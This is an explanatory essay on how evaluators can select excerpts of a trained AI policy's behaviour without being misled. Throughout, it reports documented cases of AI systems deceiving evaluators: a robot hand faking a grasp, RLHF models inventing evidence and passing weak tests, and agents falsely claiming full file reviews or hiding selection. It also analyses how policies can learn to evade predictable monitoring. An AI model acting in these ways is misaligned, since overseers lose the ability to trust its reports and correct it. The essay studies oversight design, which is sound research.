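If luck is normally distributed, the best of ten runs varies less than a single run does, so selecting the best run helps the evaluator tell good robots from bad ones. If luck is exponentially distributed, the best of ten varies more, and selection makes them harder to tell apart.

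The 19% error rate assumes that the evaluator knows there were ten runs and raises the passing score to match. An evaluator who mistakes the best run for a random one would approve almost every robot and be wrong 49% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't know the number of runs would have an error rate between these two. Di Tillio and colleagues find that not knowing how much selection took place tends to harm the evaluator, although a selected result can still be more useful than a random one.

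These models also give evaluators a reason to limit how much evidence they look at. A researcher who is allowed to pick the best result from a larger set has more reason to collect data at all, and the evaluator can gain from this. The argument is weaker for policies in simulation, where extra runs take little effort. In the models, quality is also fixed before anyone selects evidence, whereas a policy's behaviour can change during training in response to the selection.

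### Random inspection when the evaluator selects

An evaluator who chooses the excerpts avoids the operator's bias but can still choose predictably. Suppose reviewers of the parcel robot see only road crossings, because a HIGHLIGHTS-style score ranks those as most important. Driving over the grass on quiet streets saves time, and reviewers never see it, so they can't penalise it. Training will favour the shortcut because it raises the policy's reward, even if the policy has no information about the selection rule.

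Random selection leaves no safe place for faults, but it can require many excerpts. As in the near-collision example, $n$ independent random draws all miss the faults with probability $(1-f)^n$, where $f$ is the fraction of excerpts that are faulty. To catch at least one with 95% probability, this must be at most 0.05:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

The formula gives 299 excerpts if 1% are faulty and 2,995 if 0.1% are, assuming that evaluators recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, both numbers roughly double.

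Reviews can also discourage faults that they don't catch. Suppose a fault gains the policy $g$ points of reward, evaluators review each moment with probability $q$, and a reviewed fault costs $F$ points. The fault changes the expected reward by $g - qF$, so it doesn't pay if

$$qF > g$$

that is, if the review rate times the penalty exceeds the gain. If driving over the grass gains 2 points and evaluators review 1% of moments, the penalty must exceed 200. At a review rate of 10%, it must exceed 20. If evaluators recognise only half the faults, both figures double.

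The penalty must also apply to each fault separately. Suppose it is 250 points, but a delivery can lose this amount only once. A single shortcut gains 2 points and loses 2.5 on average, so it isn't worth taking. But 200 shortcuts in one delivery gain 400 points. The chance that a review catches at least one is 87%, so the expected penalty is only 217.

This calculation applies when a penalty can only follow a review, for example when a judge scores a random sample of runs and the others get a default reward. A reward model, by contrast, scores every moment, so one labelled shortcut can lower the reward for all shortcuts the model treats as similar. Deterrence then doesn't require a review each time, but it does require at least one relevant label and a model that generalises from that label to the next shortcut.

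### Requirements for robust selection

Together, these results suggest four requirements for selecting excerpts from a strategic policy's behaviour:

1. Evaluators draw the excerpts after the run has ended.
2. Nothing that the policy can observe while acting helps to predict the draw.
3. Every moment has at least some minimum chance of selection.
4. The draw covers a complete record that the policy can't edit.

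The example with a gain of 2 points, a penalty of 250 and an average review rate of 1% shows what happens when one of the four conditions fails. When all four hold, the expected penalty for a shortcut is 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points it gains.

If evaluators choose the moments in advance, the choice can leave traces, such as an extra camera or more detailed logging. A policy that can detect these traces can learn to avoid shortcuts only when the traces are present. The expected penalty for shortcuts at other times is then zero, whatever the size of $F$. Drawing excerpts after the run removes these clues. But a review after the run can't stop an accident, so dangerous tasks also need checks while the robot is moving.

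A policy can sometimes predict which deliveries will be reviewed even if they are selected after the run. If evaluators review every hundredth delivery, a policy whose inputs include the delivery number can learn to behave differently on those deliveries. Keeping the rule secret gives limited protection, because the policy can still learn from training penalties that follow the rule. Clues that only change the probability of review matter too. Suppose the review rate is 5% near the depot and 0.5% further away. The average penalty for a shortcut is then 12.5 points near the depot but only 1.25 elsewhere, so taking shortcuts still increases the policy's expected reward on most of the route.

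The minimum chance of review limits how far evaluators can concentrate on important moments. Suppose they can review 100 of 10,000 moments a day, and they use 80 reviews for road crossings and draw the other 20 at random from all moments. A quiet street then has a 0.2% chance of review, so the penalty must exceed 1,000 points to make the shortcut unprofitable. If a fault occurs in 0.1% of moments, all of them away from crossings, evaluators need 150 days to have a 95% chance of catching it, compared with 30 days if all 100 reviews were random. The minimum chance also makes reweighting possible.

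The CUDA log meets the first three requirements if evaluators read a random sample of logs, but it fails the fourth. The hidden error never entered the log, so reading more logs or choosing them less predictably wouldn't reveal it. The record would have to store error messages separately, where the agent's commands can't discard them. Lang and colleagues mention the related remedy of combining many cheap judgments of partial evidence with a few expensive ones based on full observation.

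Evaluators could also follow the logic of unravelling by treating every gap in the record as a fault. This removes the benefit of creating gaps, but it also penalises accidental ones and so can cause overjustification. Suppose the penalty for a gap is 250 points, and a detour along a well-lit street lowers the chance of one from 2% to 1%. Training would favour the detour even if it wasted time worth up to 2.5 points. A reliable recorder reduces this problem by making accidental gaps rare. Debate can also fill gaps, because a rival model has an incentive to point out what the first one left out.

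Even if selection meets all four requirements, evaluators can misread what they see. A randomly chosen clip of a robot handing over a parcel looks the same whether or not the contents are broken.

### Policies shaped by training

Deceptive inflation can occur even if the trained policy is not a rational player and has no beliefs about evaluators or plan to mislead them. Lang and colleagues' theorem compares the scores of policies and doesn't refer to intentions. If hiding errors earns more reward and the policy sometimes does it during training, reinforcement learning makes it more frequent, and the policy then meets the definition of deceptive inflation.

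The objection is stronger against predictions about exactly what a policy will do. Training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs, so a policy may never find a loophole that a rational player would use at once. Unravelling is also less certain, because it requires evaluators to become more sceptical and operators or policies to respond to that scepticism.

Deterrence can also fail because the policy never receives the penalty, which the formula doesn't account for. A person can respond to a penalty they have only read about, but a policy that learns purely by trial and error can't. Suppose the shortcut occurs in 1 of every 100 deliveries, evaluators review 0.1% of moments, and training lasts 10,000 deliveries. The policy then takes about 100 shortcuts, with a 90% chance that no review catches any of them. In that case, it receives only the gain, and even a penalty of a million points would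 have no effect. A language model that has information about the review rule might respond to the penalty without ever receiving it, in which case the economic models would describe it better.

Rare penalties are also hard to learn from when they do occur. With a review rate of 1%, a penalty of 250 and a gain of 2, a shortcut loses half a point on average, but its outcome has a standard deviation of about 25 points. The average loss reaches twice its standard error after roughly 9,900 shortcuts. With a review rate of 10% and a penalty of 25, the average loss is the same but reaches that threshold after about 900 shortcuts. When reviews take few resources, frequent reviews with smaller penalties are therefore better for training than rare reviews with very large ones.

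## Trained systems that exploited what evaluators saw, and tests of countermeasures

Trained systems have earned approval for work they did badly or not at all. Some changed how they acted in front of a fixed camera or on a fixed set of tests. Others chose the evidence that an evaluator read, such as quotations or a summary.

### A robot hand in front of a ball

In 2017, OpenAI used people's judgments of video clips to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. Lang and colleagues point out that evaluators couldn't tell this from a real grasp because they saw the scene from only one angle. This is a simple example of deceptive inflation because the camera stayed where it was and only the policy's behaviour changed.

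OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. More clips from the same camera would not have helped, just as reading more logs would not have revealed the hidden CUDA errors. OpenAI describes one robot and doesn't report how many training runs went wrong, so the case shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does.

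### References that the model chooses

WebGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that searches the web, collects quotations and uses them to answer questions. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a reward model on people's comparisons of its answers. The quotations made judging easier, because evaluators could check a claim against its sources instead of researching it themselves. But the model chose the sources, and Nakano and colleagues warn that this procedure rewards references that evaluators find convincing, even ones that don't fairly represent the evidence.

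WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question, which the researchers saw as an early sign of cherry-picking. This is weak evidence, since a model can accept a false assumption without looking for quotations that support it.

People's preferences also can't show whether the reward model favored better evidence or more persuasive evidence. The largest model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a program kept the one that the reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers to ordinary ones from the same model 68% of the time. Either explanation would fit that result, and evaluators found it hard to spot subtle false statements.

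### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. One model chose between two answers to each question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the passage, but only three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read, so the model's argument probably influenced which parts the evaluators checked.

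Another model wrote programs, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to check each one. They could run their own tests. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and had evaluators judge the answers from before and after training. Evaluators did not know which version had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgments on this task and once with one that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers automatically rewarded solutions that passed the two simplest tests available.

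| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so changes in which questions the model could answer don't distort it.

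Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the errors. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two question-answering cases and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible people don't explain them either. The programming result is less certain, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

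In question answering, the trained policy sometimes picked fragments of the passage that supported a wrong answer, or invented evidence. It had also invented evidence before training, but people found that evidence less convincing. In programming, wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some from after training passed every test the evaluator wrote.

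The researchers also trained models that were rewarded for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The cause was therefore the gap between the reward and correctness, not reinforcement learning itself.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing, so a detector that works on deliberately trained deception may miss deception that arises from ordinary training.

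These models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. But this is the strongest of these cases because its before-and-after design links the change to training.

### Agents' reports of their own work

An agent's closing report is also an excerpt, written by the agent itself. In September 2025, Dataconomy's *OpenAI research finds AI models can scheme and deliberately deceive users* quoted OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba as saying that ChatGPT, when asked to build a website, may claim it did a great job when it didn't. Zaremba called such deceptions petty and said that OpenAI had not seen consequential scheming in ordinary use.

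Developers now report such failures in system cards, which describe a new model and its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case where the model edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified". According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model did something that users would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks by OpenAI employees. That figure includes other misconduct, such as uploading sensitive data, but it leaves out any false reports that nobody detected.

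Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports with complete records in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to say how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's input, and the instructions did not encourage lying. A program counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's input. Another language model then checked whether the report admitted any gap.

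Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs with a misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% |
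| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 96% |

The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read from every file. An evaluator who saw only the report would have given credit for both kinds of review. Agents can also pass on other agents' errors. Smyth and colleagues cite a system card in which Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can repeat its subagents' claims without verifying them.

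Unlike the experiment by Wen and colleagues, this one tested finished models, so it can't show that training on evaluators' verdicts caused the misleading reports. The percentages also depend heavily on the task. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own test, Fable 5 summarized code dishonestly only 4.6% of the time, down from 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40% of all runs. Neither test measures a general rate of dishonesty, because the researchers chose the situations.

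Some agents leave out how they selected their results. In InnovationEval, a test described in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), research agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result on each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their records showed they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after a correction for selection that went beyond the task's rules. Each submitted number was real, so checking the numbers one by one would not have exposed the problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds, so checking the outcome isn't enough either.

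Anthropic reports in a June 2026 system card that recent models can easily tell many test scenarios apart from at least some kinds of ordinary use. Even a random sample of excerpts from tests may therefore misrepresent how a model behaves outside tests.

### Debate over a few pixels

Nakano and colleagues suggest debate as a remedy for one-sided references, with models trained to find evidence both for and against a claim. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei had tested a very simple version with images of handwritten digits. Two programs see the whole digit, and a judge sees only the pixels they reveal. The judge is a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels.

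1. One player argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.
2. They take turns revealing one pixel each, up to a total of four or six. They can choose which pixels to show but can't alter them.
3. The judge picks the label that fits the revealed pixels better.

In one version, both players commit to a label before the first pixel is shown. In the other, the liar can change its claim during the game and wins if the judge picks any wrong digit. The table shows how often the correct label won, averaged over games where the honest player went first and games where it went second.

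| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no players | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, both commit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The researchers played the game against each of the nine possible lies and counted an image as a success only if the honest player beat them all. Success is therefore not necessarily easier when both players commit, even though the judge then compares only two labels. Commitment helps because the honest player can concentrate on pixels that rule out one particular lie. Without commitment, the honest player won only 51.0% of four-pixel games when it moved first, barely better than random pixels.

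These figures compare two opposed selectors with random selection. Irving and colleagues did not test having one player choose all the pixels, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a biased selector gains without opposition.

The liar did best when it claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest player couldn't prove that a 5 wasn't an 8 by pointing to the blank space where an 8 would have a line. The same weakness matters for longer records, because a debater who can only show clips of what the parcel robot did can't easily show that it never checked for cyclists.

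Digits are also easier to judge than a forty-minute delivery, because the complete image settles the question, every revealed pixel is genuine, and the judge can't misread a pixel. The players had unlimited access to the judge and searched through 10,000 possible continuations before each move. This approximates ideal play in a tiny game, but it doesn't show that two trained language models would play well. Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear.

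Tests with written arguments have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) supports the approach, based on debates in which debaters quoted evidence and the judge could respond between turns. It also cites earlier experiments in which debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

### A helpful and a deceptive selector

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), a classifier called Arthur receives a small part of an input from one of two selectors. Merlin picks evidence that should lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana picks evidence that should lead it to the wrong one. Unlike the judge in debate, Arthur isn't told which selector chose the evidence. It can also answer "don't know".

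Morgana's role is to stop Merlin and Arthur from developing a code. Suppose they classify pictures of boats and islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin could always show sea for a boat and sky for an island. Arthur would then be right every time, although neither patch is evidence of what the picture shows. Morgana can exploit this code by showing the sky from a picture of a boat, which makes Arthur answer "island". Arthur's best response is to answer "don't know" to both patches, and Merlin then has to show part of a boat.

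Two measurements on test data indicate whether the evidence can be trusted. *Completeness* is how often Arthur is right when Merlin selects, and *soundness* is how often Morgana fails to make Arthur choose the wrong class. Wäldchen and colleagues use them to bound *precision*, the average probability that another input with the same piece of evidence belongs to the same class. For two equally common classes,

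$$\text{precision} \ge 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \epsilon_c + \kappa\epsilon_s/\alpha}$$

where $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ are the shortfalls from perfect completeness and soundness. The number $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success at finding convincing evidence with Merlin's. The number $\kappa$ is high if a type of evidence is spread over many inputs in one class but crowded into a few in the other, which lets Merlin use uninformative evidence at little risk.

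If both shortfalls are 5% and $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are 1, precision is at least 90%. This guarantee falls to 85% if Morgana is only half as successful as Merlin, or to 71% if $\kappa$ is 6 instead.

Long runs could weaken the guarantee much further. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ can't exceed the number of pieces of evidence in an input, but have no way to confirm that it is small for a given dataset. A forty-minute delivery contains 1,200 two-second clips, so in the worst case $\kappa$ would be 1,200, and the same 5% shortfalls would leave no guarantee. In the researchers' tests on digits, the bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels, but much looser when it could show only a few.

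They also tested whether Merlin could hide a bias. Using census records, they trained a classifier to accept only men, while Merlin showed it one of 12 facts about each person and was penalized for showing their sex. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and the classifier still discriminated. With soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing sex. When the researchers raised the penalty, Merlin hid sex again, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so the discrimination stopped.

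The researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from the data because both are closely linked to sex, so Merlin could use them to signal it. An opponent can therefore expose a code that Merlin and Arthur invent, but not a correlation that exists in the data. An auditor who supplied the opponent would also need it to be about as powerful as the company's own selector. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on this method with encoded concepts. Neither work applies the method to reward models or to records of an agent's behaviour.

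### A fair-looking sample of unfair decisions

A company can also invite outsiders to check a published sample of its decisions. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) examines whether an auditor would notice if the company kept its decision rule unchanged but picked the sample to look fair.

In their simulated example, a lender approves people in one group if their income is above 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, but requires 0.5 from people in another. Incomes are evenly spread, so the lender approves 70% of the first group and 50% of the second. From 1,000 such decisions, an algorithm selected 200 in which the two groups' approval rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, while keeping the sample otherwise as similar as possible to the full set.

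The auditor had the incomes and groups of 200 other applicants drawn at random, but not the lender's decisions about them. A standard statistical test compared their incomes with those in the published sample, both overall and within each group. At the algorithm's best setting, the test flagged the published sample about 5% of the time, the rate expected for an honestly drawn sample. A cruder method, which only balanced the number of approvals and rejections, was easier to detect.

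The researchers got similar results with real data. In one test, they used records of criminal defendants in Florida, where a risk-scoring program tended to give black defendants higher scores than white ones. They selected 2,000 of 4,000 records so that the gap was much smaller. At the best setting, an auditor who measured the selection's distance from 1,278 other records could not distinguish it from a random selection.

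To catch the lender, the auditor would need to notice that the sample contains too few approved people from the favoured group or too few rejected people from the other, which is hard to tell from incomes alone. If the auditor instead chose 200 applicants at random and obtained the lender's decisions about them, a standard test would detect the gap between 70% and 50% more than 80% of the time.

An auditor of the parcel robot could likewise pick delivery numbers at random and ask for those records, as long as the operator can't leave bad deliveries off the list.
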